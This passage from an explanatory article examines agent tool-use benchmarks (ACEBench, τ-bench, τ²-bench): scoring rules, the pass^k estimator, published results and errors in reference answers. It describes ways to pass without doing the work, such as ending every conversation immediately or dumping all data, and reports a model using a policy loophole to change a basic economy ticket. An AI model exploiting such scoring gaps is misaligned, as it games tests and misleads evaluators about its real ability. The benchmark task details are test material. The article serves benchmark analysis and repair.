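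A model's mistakes don't affect later turns. In Hugging Face's runs, each turn is a separate item that comes with a recording of the conversation so far. DeepSeek-R1 failed the first two turns of a conversation about hiking in the Smoky Mountains but passed the third, because the recording continued as if it had got the first two right. According to EvalScope, a conversation counts as correct only if the model gets every turn right. In a three-turn conversation about a trip to Rome, DeepSeek-R1 correctly booked a cooking class and a taxi but didn't make the call required in the last turn, so the whole conversation counted as wrong.

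In the Agent conversations, GPT-4o plays the user and replies to whatever the model writes. A call with the wrong details changes the sandbox, and the model has to deal with the result. These tasks can show whether a model loses track of what it has already done or stops before finishing. BFCL's multi-turn tests also run the model's calls, but the user's messages are scripted.

The simulated user is instructed to raise one request at a time and not to invent facts or offer help unprompted. It must also give all the information needed for the current step, such as a reminder's title, description and time, so a model has less need to ask questions than it would with most customers. Most of ACEBench's testing of whether a model recognizes missing information is in its Special items.

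### The cost of evaluation

Chen and colleagues present ACEBench as avoiding the cost of using language models for evaluation. In their comparison with other benchmarks, "LLM-free" refers only to how a benchmark scores results, and all three parts of ACEBench are LLM-free in that sense. A tester still needs a second language model to run ACEBench.

EvalScope needs a second language model only for ACEBench's 30 multi-turn Agent tasks, about 3% of the English items. StableToolBench needs a judge for all 765 of its tasks, so ACEBench should be considerably cheaper to run. τ-bench also uses a program to check the final database, so ACEBench's saving over it comes from simulating fewer conversations.

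The simulated user still makes the results less repeatable. Hugging Face's runs used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to play the user, but EvalScope lets the tester choose any model. If the tester doesn't choose one, the conversations with a simulated user fail and score zero, which lowers the overall score by up to 7.7 points.

### The overall score

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall = *A* × Normal + *B* × Special + *C* × Agent

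Each weight depends on the square root of the number of items *n* in that part. For Normal:

*A* = √*n*_Normal / (√*n*_Normal + √*n*_Special + √*n*_Agent)

*B* and *C* have the same denominator, and their numerators are √*n*_Special and √*n*_Agent. EvalScope gives the weights as 0.578, 0.2676 and 0.1545. These weights correspond to 700, 150 and 50 items, which fits the English data if the 223 recorded turns come from 100 conversations. If the weights were proportional to these counts, the Agent tasks would make up less than 6% of the score. Using square roots raises their share to about 15%.

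On the English version, GPT-4o scored 82.5% on Normal, 92.7% on Special and 56.0% on Agent:

0.578 × 82.5 + 0.2676 × 92.7 + 0.1545 × 56.0 ≈ 81.1

The Agent score is the unweighted average of end-to-end accuracy on the multi-step and multi-turn tasks. Process accuracy does not count towards the overall score.

The Agent set has few tasks for its weight in the overall score. In English, one multi-step task counts for about 0.39 points of that score, while one single-turn item counts for 0.05. For a model that succeeds half the time, the Agent score has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way from chance alone. Adding the Chinese version helps less than adding 50 new tasks would, because its tasks are parallel to the English ones. The set can separate a strong model from a weak one, but a five-point gap is very weak evidence that one model is better.

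### Results from 2024 models

Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested date from 2024. These are some of their results for the two languages combined:

| Model | Normal (%) | Special (%) | Agent (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 93.0 | 63.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.1 | 80.7 | 60.8 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 34.5 | 74.8 |
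| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9 | 77.4 | 39.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.5 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 60.4 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 75.6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 45.7 |

A model can score very differently on the three parts. DeepSeek-V3 was about one point behind GPT-4o on Normal but 29 behind on Agent, a gap too large to be due to chance. Watt-Tool-8B, a small model trained for tool calling, matched Llama-3.1-70B on Normal but failed almost every test in the other two parts. Chen and colleagues conclude that such training makes models worse at following unfamiliar instructions. That is plausible, but a model trained to write only calls would also struggle to produce the fixed sentences in Special, and these results don't show which explanation is right.

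On Agent tasks, models often completed much of the process and still missed the final state:

| Model | End-to-end: multi-turn (%) | End-to-end: multi-step (%) | Process: multi-turn (%) | Process: multi-step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 85.0 | 66.0 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.5 | 37.5 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.5 | 57.5 | 41.5 | 76.5 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 8.5 | 25.0 | 33.5 | 42.5 |

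All four models reached the right final state less often in multi-turn tasks, where the user speaks more than once, than in multi-step tasks. The two sets contain different tasks, so the conversation may account for only part of the difference.

On Normal items, wrong argument values were the most common error for every model. In one item, the user gave a device's identifier as GPS-7524 and immediately corrected it to GPS-7526, but the model used the earlier number. Output format errors came second, while wrong function names and argument types were rarer. On Agent tasks, models made faulty calls, broke the scenario's rules or lost information from earlier in the conversation.

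Some errors depend on how much the prompt explains. Qwen2.5-14B's score on English Normal items fell from 56.3% with the full prompt to 47.5% with a minimal one. The full prompt tells the model to use the user's original text for values and to leave out optional arguments the user has not mentioned. Without these instructions, a model has to guess the benchmark's conventions, and its wrong guesses appear as argument errors.

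Scores also vary with the language of the test. GPT-4o scored 89.6% in Chinese and 81.1% in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.6% in Chinese and 62.2% in English. It seems unlikely that both models were better at Chinese. The Chinese items may be easier or allow a wider range of answers. The leaderboard figures in Chen and colleagues' project notes, including GPT-4o's 89.6%, match the Chinese results, so comparing them with English scores from other papers is misleading.

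### Later scores

Later scores are scattered across papers, and many cover only part of the benchmark. The November 2025 version of the ACEBench paper adds Kimi K2, a large open model from July 2025, which scored 77.4% overall in English. Kimi K2 beat GPT-4o on Agent tasks by 65.0% to 56.0%, but trailed it by 3.6 points on Normal and 11.4 on Special, where exact format and wording matter more.

Wizwand's *Agent Performance on ACEBench-en*, a page that collects results from other sources, lists English scores dated February 2026:

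| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 79.3 |

The page labels these figures only "accuracy". If they are overall scores, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o did in Chen and colleagues' own tests. GPT-5 is stronger by most other measures, so differences in testing or the limits of the recorded answers are a better explanation than a loss of ability.

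*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) reports that HEART, a system that adds reusable tool-handling components to a language model, scored 86.9% overall, 83.5% on Normal multi-turn items and 72.3% on Agent tasks. The study compares HEART with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and other models from Chen and colleagues' table, which are weak by the standards of September 2026. GPT-4o's overall score was only 1.5 points lower than HEART's.

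*ToolLoop* (2026) reports an "overall" score of 72.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic tool-use data, up from 64.9% before that training. This score averages four Normal categories and leaves out Special and Agent, so it is not comparable with the other overall scores. All the fine-tuned models in the study got worse at using the user's profile. Training on 60,000 examples from an earlier dataset, APIGen, lowered the profile score from 64.0% to 54.0%.

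Agent scores need the most care, because testers have changed how these tasks are run and scored. *MUA-RL* replaced the official prompted calling with native function calling, and *FAMA* mainly used 30 of the 50 tasks. An earlier version of EvalScope's harness reported process accuracy as the main Agent score unless the model itself returned a description of the final state. This could have raised Hammer2.1-7B's reported score on multi-turn tasks from 8.5% to 33.5%. The current version runs the model's calls and checks the final state.

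### Corrections to the answers

On 29 October 2025, nine months after the first release, Chen and colleagues corrected the accepted answers to three atom items, one each for numbers, lists and fixed options. Together, these items are worth about 0.3 points of the overall score in one language, so the correction cannot have changed many models' rankings. The wrong answers had passed three rounds of review, and the scores in earlier papers are still based on them.

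Corrections to the Agent tasks could matter more, since each task makes up so much of the score. Hugging Face warns that its Agent runs used data that predates a correction to some of these tasks. Two papers that report ACEBench Agent scores may therefore have tested their models against different target states.

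## τ-bench's design and its reliability measure

τ-bench uses a simulated user in every task, while ACEBench uses one in only 30 of its English tasks. τ-bench also gives the model a company's written policy to follow. Yao and colleagues ran each task several times, because a company that serves many customers needs a model that succeeds consistently.

### The shop and the airline

The original benchmark of 2024 has two domains, an online shop and an airline.

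| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |

The model can access the database only through tools. It reads records with tools such as `get_order_details` and changes them with tools such as `cancel_pending_order`. Each domain also has a calculator and a tool that transfers the customer to a human agent.

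The model receives the policy in its prompt. In the shop, it must identify customers by email address, or by name and zip code, even if they offer a user ID. Before changing the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. A customer can return or exchange items from an order only once, so the model must collect all the items before making the call.

The tools enforce some of these rules. The exchange tool returns an error if the order's status is not "delivered", if a new item is out of stock, or if a gift card does not cover the price difference. The model has to apply other rules itself. An airline passenger gets between zero and three free bags, depending on membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the model enters.

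The airline's rules also interact. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. But she booked it 21 hours ago, and the policy lets any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking, so the model can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the tested model isn't given. GPT-4 receives the conversation but not the tool calls, and it writes a stop marker when it has finished. The tested model may take up to 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages.

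### From request to score

In one retail task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She has to mention both requests together. If she can do only one, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very brief.

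She can indeed do only one. A return changes the order's status to "return requested", and the exchange tool accepts only orders marked "delivered". A successful run could go like this:

1. The model asks Mei for her name and zip code and finds her account.
2. It reads her order and checks the status.
3. It looks up the shop's pet beds and office chairs and finds the cheapest available version of each.
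4. It explains that she must choose, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
5. Mei chooses the return. The model lists the details and she confirms.
6. The model makes the only call that changes the database. It calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and Mei's credit card as the refund method.

When Mei ends the conversation, the harness multiplies two checks:

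*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

The first, *r*_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference solution leaves. The second, *r*_output, is 1 if the model's messages contain all the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0, and a model that fails either check fails the task. A model that returned the bottle but never mentioned the $41.64 would score 0.

The search only checks that the required text appears, so it would pass a message that attached the two amounts to the wrong options and fail one that rounded $54.04 to $54.

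### Making one outcome correct

Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's preferences into the simulated user's instructions so that each task would have a single correct outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated user might choose a credit card in one run and PayPal in the next, and the final databases would differ.

Another customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and RGB lighting, which is out of stock. The shop has two other full-size clicky keyboards, one with a white backlight and one with none. According to his instructions, he would accept a keyboard without a backlight, so only one choice is correct.

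The researchers kept revising each task's instructions after trial runs with GPT-4 Turbo until they were confident that no ambiguity remained. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with success rates at or near zero. Such a task may be hard, but it may also have two reasonable outcomes, only one of which is in the reference solution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly advises that a task frontier models fail in every one of many runs is usually broken.

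This method is less likely to catch an error in a reference solution if the model makes the same error. The researchers could create reference solutions by copying and editing a model's calls, so a mistake they missed could become the recorded answer, and the success rate would still look normal. They acknowledge that using GPT-4 Turbo to refine the instructions may have introduced some bias.

### Passing without following the policy

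Yao and colleagues say a score of 1 may be necessary for a successful conversation but is not sufficient. Suppose the model returned Mei's bottle without first asking her to confirm, which would break one of the shop's most important rules. The database would be the same as after a correct run, so the model would still pass if the messages contained both amounts. Skipping the identity check wouldn't change the database either.

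A few tasks may indirectly catch a model that fails to ask for confirmation. In one, a customer asks to exchange a desk lamp and a water bottle, but her instructions tell her to exchange only the lamp if the model asks her to confirm. A model that exchanged both without asking would leave the database in the wrong state.

A model can also fail a task despite serving the customer well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy, although its solution was better for the customer. Yao and colleagues suggest using a language model to check whether the tested model followed particular rules. This could catch a missing confirmation, but the judging model's own errors would affect the scores.

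### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

Researchers who test code generation often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a model solved 28.8% of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k is a sensible measure when automatic tests can pick out the program that works, but it doesn't suit tasks like cancelling a customer's booking, where an airline can't make 100 attempts and keep the best one.

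Pass@k can also make a poor system look good. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, points out that a system with a 5% success rate has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He considers pass^k better suited to people who need every step of a job to work.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") for this purpose. It is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, then for that task

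pass^k = *p*^*k*

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A tester does not know *p*, only that *c* out of *n* runs succeeded. Using *c*/*n* in place of *p* gives a biased estimate. The solution is to consider every possible group of *k* runs. Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Of these groups, C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures, which gives the estimates

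pass^k ≈ average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k ≈ average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The estimate is an average over all groups of size *k*, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for pass@k. Each group has probability *p*^*k* of containing only successes, so the average has expected value *p*^*k*, even though the groups overlap. By the same argument, the expected value for groups containing only failures is (1 − *p*)^*k*.

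Chen, Tworek and colleagues prove the result for pass@k algebraically, and their proof adapts easily to pass^k:

```
E[C(c,k) / C(n,k)]
  = Σ  C(i,k)/C(n,k) · C(n,i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = p^k · Σ  C(n−k, i−k) · p^(i−k) · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = p^k
```

Both sums run from *i* = *k* to *n*, where *i* is a possible number of successes. The second line uses the identity C(*i*, *k*) · C(*n*, *i*) = C(*n*, *k*) · C(*n* − *k*, *i* − *k*). The remaining sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of successes in *n* − *k* runs, so it equals 1.

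Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, and *k* is 4. Of the C(8, 4) = 70 possible groups of four runs, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would have given 0.32 for pass^4. To see why this method is biased, suppose that the true success rate is 0.75, so that the true pass^4 really is 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316. Eight runs could then turn out as follows:

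| Successes in 8 runs | Chance of this result (%) | Estimate of pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 26.7 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 31.1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| 3 or fewer | 2.7 | 0 |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.316, the true value. Raising *c*/8 to the fourth power instead would give estimates that average 0.39. The estimate for a single task is very noisy, so testers need to average it over many tasks.

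The choice of formula can change published results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests models on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, and uses the biased formula for pass^20. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, so the unbiased estimate is 44/507, or 8.7%, compared with the reported 11.75%.

### Equal averages, different reliability

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each succeed in half of their runs. Model A always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while Model B has a 50% chance of success on every task.

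| | pass^1 (%) | pass^8 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

A company could give Model A the kinds of request it always handles correctly and send the others to staff, but it couldn't do this with Model B, which handles no kind of request correctly every time.

A model's pass^k is lowest, at (pass^1)^*k*, when all tasks are equally hard for it, and highest, at pass^1, when it either always or never succeeds at each task. Anthropic calculates that a system with a 75% success rate per attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This is right for a single task, but a model that averages 75% over a benchmark could have a pass^3 anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

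Real models fall between these extremes. Sierra's *tau bench*, the notes to the benchmark's code, gives these scores for retail:

| Model | pass^1 (%) | pass^2 (%) | pass^3 (%) | pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 69.2 | 57.6 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 62.6 | 50.6 | 43.5 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 49.1 | 43.0 | 38.3 |

GPT-4o scored 60.4% on pass^1 and 38.3% on pass^4. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^4 would have been 0.604⁴, or about 13%. The higher score means that GPT-4o succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely on others. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 2.2 points on pass^1 but by only 0.4 on pass^4.

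The ranking of more recent models can depend on the measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on average success (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%). Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

In τ-bench, pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The customer's instructions and the initial database stay the same across attempts, and only the wording of the conversation varies. A pass^8 of 25% therefore doesn't mean a 25% chance of serving eight different customers correctly. A model that averages 61.2% has about a 2% chance (0.612⁸) of succeeding at eight tasks drawn at random.

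The formulas also assume runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that repeated runs can share conditions such as a prompt template or the state of a cache. A flaw in the template, for example, may cause the same failure in all eight runs.

### Results from 2024

Yao and colleagues ran each task at least three times. They set the tested model to vary its output as little as possible and let the simulated user vary more. All the models used native function calling except Llama 3, which wrote its calls as text.

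| Model | Retail, pass^1 (%) | Airline, pass^1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4-32k | 56.5 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Large | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.0 | 14.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.4 | 26.0 |
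| Llama 3 70B | 14.8 | 14.4 |

GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was about 25%, so even the best model of the time was far from dependable. These scores are now out of date, and Sierra later reported that the best models averaged above 80% in retail.

The models rank differently in the two domains. Claude 3 Opus trailed GPT-4o by 17 points in retail but only half a point in the airline domain, where Mixtral 8x22B also did surprisingly well. With 50 airline tasks, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better.

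Repeated runs were also expensive. A retail task cost $0.38 for GPT-4o and $0.23 for the simulated user, so one run of all 115 tasks cost about $70. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs, or about $560 per model. Input, mainly the policy and the tool descriptions, made up nearly 96% of the GPT-4o cost.

### Removing the policy

To find out how much the models used the policy, the researchers removed it from the prompt:

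| Model and domain | With policy (%) | Without policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, retail | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, airline | 10.8 | 9.6 |

GPT-4o's airline score with the policy is two points lower here than in the main results, and the paper does not explain why. The drop is more than 20 points from either score. GPT-4o was using the airline's rules, which it could not have worked out from common sense alone, while GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have got little from them.

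Yao and colleagues conclude that most successes in retail came from using the tools in a common-sense way. The scoring may exaggerate this, because a model that isn't given the policy can pass without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires.

The researchers also compared native function calling with two methods in which the model writes its actions as text. Function calling did best in retail with the strongest models. Of the two text methods, the one in which the model wrote its reasoning before each action did better.

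### Where GPT-4o failed

Yao and colleagues examined one GPT-4o run of each retail task. Of the 115 runs, 40 failed. In 36 of these they blamed the model:

- In 20 runs, it entered a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.
- In 9 runs, it made the wrong kind of call, usually because it had misunderstood or ignored a rule.
- In 7 runs, it completed only part of a request.

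Yusuf Rossi's task shows how breaking a rule can end a conversation. He wanted to exchange a thermostat as well as the keyboard. GPT-4o exchanged the keyboard first, which changed the order's status, so the tool rejected the second exchange and GPT-4o transferred him to a human agent. The simulated user had approved the first exchange but had not been given the shop's rule.

In another task, a customer named Mei Patel needed her address corrected in her profile and on two orders, and wanted an easier jigsaw puzzle. GPT-4o made three of the four changes but missed one of the orders, so it scored zero, the same as a model that had done nothing. Tasks that required more changes to the database were generally harder.

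In the desk lamp task, it is harder to say whether the model or the simulated user was at fault. The user was instructed to get a lamp less bright than its current medium-brightness one. GPT-4o offered a medium-brightness lamp and a low-brightness one, and the user chose the medium, against its instructions. Yao and colleagues count this as the model's error, although a user who followed the instructions would have chosen the low-brightness one.

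The 2025 conference version of the τ-bench paper compares four ways of running the simulated user on the airline tasks. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 30.0%, when the simulated user wrote out its reasoning before each message, to 40.6%, when it revised its messages after a check by a language model. The original method gave 36.7%. The researchers also read 50 failed runs for each method and attributed only one or two of each 50 to the simulated user.

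That share depends on how they judged cases like the lamp. They also read only failed conversations, so they could not have found any in which the simulated user helped the model to pass. The test did not compare the simulated user's behaviour with that of real customers.

The remaining four of GPT-4o's 40 retail failures came from typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. The researchers corrected these faults, which they had found only by reading failed runs after more than 40 trial runs of every retail task.

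## Errors in τ-bench's tasks and the versions that followed

Yao and colleagues checked τ-bench's tasks by reading failed runs, which can't reveal tasks that a model passes without doing the work. Their checks also missed many wrong reference answers in the airline tasks. Outside researchers documented both problems in 2025. Sierra has since corrected many tasks and added tests of technical support, banking and voice calls.

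### Passing by doing nothing

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The model should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. If the task also has no required text, a model that returns an empty response passes both of τ-bench's checks, because the database matches and there is no text to search for.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a program that ended every conversation immediately. It scored 38% in the airline domain and 6% in retail, or about 19 of 50 tasks and 7 of 115. The program behaves the same way in every run, so its airline pass^k is also 38% for any *k*. Its airline score is higher than that of every model in τ-bench's original results, where GPT-4o led with 35.2%. A later reasoning model, o3-mini-high, scored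 35%, according to Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

A model can earn these 38 points of the airline score fairly by reading the booking and refusing, as the tasks ask. Low scores are harder to trust, because a weak model that rarely manages to change anything can get many of these points by accident. This may help explain Mixtral 8x22B's surprisingly good airline score in 2024.

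A program can also pass some tasks by writing out all the data. These tasks leave the database unchanged but require a short string, such as "4", in the model's messages, and the full data will include that string somewhere. Zhu and colleagues' version of this program scored 40% in the airline domain and 9.6% in retail, passing one more airline task and about four more retail tasks than a program that does nothing.

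Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It recommends that benchmarks require answers that are hard to guess, use text searches that a model can't pass by listing every possible answer, and publish, beside the models' scores, the score of a program that does nothing. The researchers demonstrated a repair on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rather than on τ-bench. One possible repair for τ-bench is to require the model to look up the booking before it refuses, but this could fail a model that learned the same fact another way.

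### Wrong answers and vague instructions

HAL, a Princeton University project that runs models on agent benchmarks, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The most detailed public audit is in *SABER* (2025), for which Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task. HAL links to this paper, so the two lists may not be independent.

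| Type of error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer breaks the policy | A passenger on a delayed flight gets a $150 certificate without changing or cancelling the booking | No certificate |
| Recorded answer has wrong details | A booking names Aarav Sanchez as the passenger | The passenger is Raj Sanchez |
| Recorded answer has a wrong charge | A customer pays for two bags that should be free | No charge for the bags |
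| Only one of several good outcomes passes | An order's cancellation reason must be "no longer needed" | "Ordered by mistake" also passes |
| Instruction is too vague | A customer pays with "the credit card" but has two on file | A fuller instruction |
| Request is impossible | A task refers to a date in the past | HAL leaves the task out |

Vague instructions were the most common problem. Cuadron and colleagues found them in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They estimate that errors limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail.

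They released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, original (%) | Airline, corrected (%) | Retail, original (%) | Retail, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

On the original airline tasks, the three models are within six points of each other and GPT-5 is last. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 leads by almost seven points and Qwen3 trails it by 20. The errors had hidden a large difference between the models. Some of the increase may come from the simulated user's fuller instructions, which let it give the model more information.

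Some of the listed corrections shouldn't affect scores. Six of the 18 retail corrections only allow the same changes in a different order, and two more replace lookups or remove a calculation. τ-bench compares final databases, so a model that worked in any of these ways would already have passed.

At least one correction is debatable. In the task, a customer who wants to cancel a booking says that someone has already approved the cancellation by phone. The correction changed the expected answer from leaving the booking alone to cancelling it. But the original task may have been meant to test whether the model would accept a claim it couldn't verify, in which case the correction removed that test.

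A recorded answer can also be too narrow because its writer overlooked a route that the policy allows. Anthropic described such a case when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, and the recorded answer was a refusal because the airline doesn't allow changes to these tickets. But the policy lets customers upgrade their cabin and change regular economy flights. Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. It failed because the database no longer matched the recorded answer, though a model that did nothing would probably have passed.

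Cuadron and colleagues treat upgrading first as a proper way to change a basic economy ticket, and their corrected answers to another task allow it. An airline might still see this as a loophole to close, and the policy doesn't say whether customers may upgrade only to get around the rule.

HAL removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a best score of 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks, compared with 58.8% on all 50. The average over the 13 systems listed rises from 44% to 62%. If the pages for the full and reduced sets list the same systems, these passed about a quarter of their runs on the removed tasks. Some of those tasks may have been hard as well as faulty, so the errors may not account for the whole rise. The reduced set is also small, so each task counts for almost four percentage points.

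HAL found another error in the software around the models. Its "few-shot" agent put worked examples in the model's prompt, and some of these came from the test itself. HAL removed all of that agent's results on 8 December 2025, according to *TAU-bench Airline*. The remaining results come from an agent that uses ordinary tool calling.

### Shared control in τ²-bench

In the original τ-bench, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for checking and changing it. The model has 13 tools of its own, which work on the phone company's records. If a customer abroad has no mobile data, for instance, the model can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode.

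Barres and colleagues describe this set-up as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is a standard model of several players who act on a shared situation that each can see only in part. It has seven components:

(*S*, {*A*ᵢ}, {*O*ᵢ}, *T*, *R*, *U*, *M*), where *i* is either the agent (the tested model) or the user

- *S* is the set of states. A state includes the company's records, the phone's settings and the history of the conversation.
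- *A*ᵢ is the set of actions open to player *i*, each of which is a tool call or a message.
- *O*ᵢ is the set of things player *i* can observe, namely its own tools' results and the other player's messages.
- *T* is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and gives the next state and what the players observe.
- *R* is the reward, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the state.
- *U* is the set of instructions, including the customer's scenario and the company's policy.
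- *M* is the set of possible messages.

The telecom tasks differ from the others because the model and the simulated customer observe different things. Only one of them acts at a time. The model can't see the phone's settings, so it has to ask the customer to check them and then interpret the reply. The customer's tools return plain descriptions, and the simulated customer mostly follows the model's requests, so it doesn't have to work out the repair.

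A program generates the tasks from small faults. Each fault has three parts, as in this example:

```
set up:   set_airplane_mode(True)
repair:   toggle_airplane_mode()
check:    assert_service_status("connected")
```

The researchers sorted the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that can't occur together in the same group. To make a task, the program takes at most one fault from each group and combines their parts. It then runs the set-up and the repairs to confirm that every check passes and that the problem remains until all the repairs are complete. This testing rules out the kind of error in a recorded repair that can occur in a handwritten airline answer.

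This method produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114. Each task combines two to nine faults and concerns a loss of service, mobile data or picture messages. Picture-message problems need six actions on average and as many as 12, because the model may have to restore service and data first. Some of the simulated customers have a persona, such as an office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions or a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms.

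τ²-bench can score a task by comparing databases, searching the model's messages, looking for particular actions, testing conditions in the final state or checking a written statement about the conversation. The telecom tasks only test conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. A model that does nothing fails any task with a fault to repair. The drawback is that these tests look only at the conditions the task names, so a model could make an unnecessary change elsewhere and still pass.

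Models from early 2025 did poorly in the telecom domain. GPT-4.1 scored 34% there, compared with 74% in the retail domain and 56% in the airline domain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest telecom score, 49%.

To find out whether the models failed at working out the repair or at guiding the customer, Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in three settings:

- In the normal setting, the model and the customer each control their own tools.
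- In the no-user setting, the model reads a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools itself.
- In the oracle-plan setting, the model receives the full list of correct calls but still has to get the customer to make some of them.

GPT-4.1 scored 34% in the normal setting, 18 points lower than in the no-user setting, and o4-mini scored 42%, 25 points lower. So even with full control, GPT-4.1 would have failed about half of the tasks and o4-mini about a third. Both models also did better with the plan, and o4-mini gained more. They had serious difficulty both guiding a customer and working out what to do.

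Communication probably accounts for only part of the drop between the first two settings. The written summary includes what counts as success, which a customer might not mention, and without a simulated user there are no user mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made a mistake serious enough to prevent success in 6% of the telecom conversations they read.

Longer repairs were much harder in both settings. In the normal setting, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Success stayed higher in the no-user setting, but the gap shrank as the number of actions grew.

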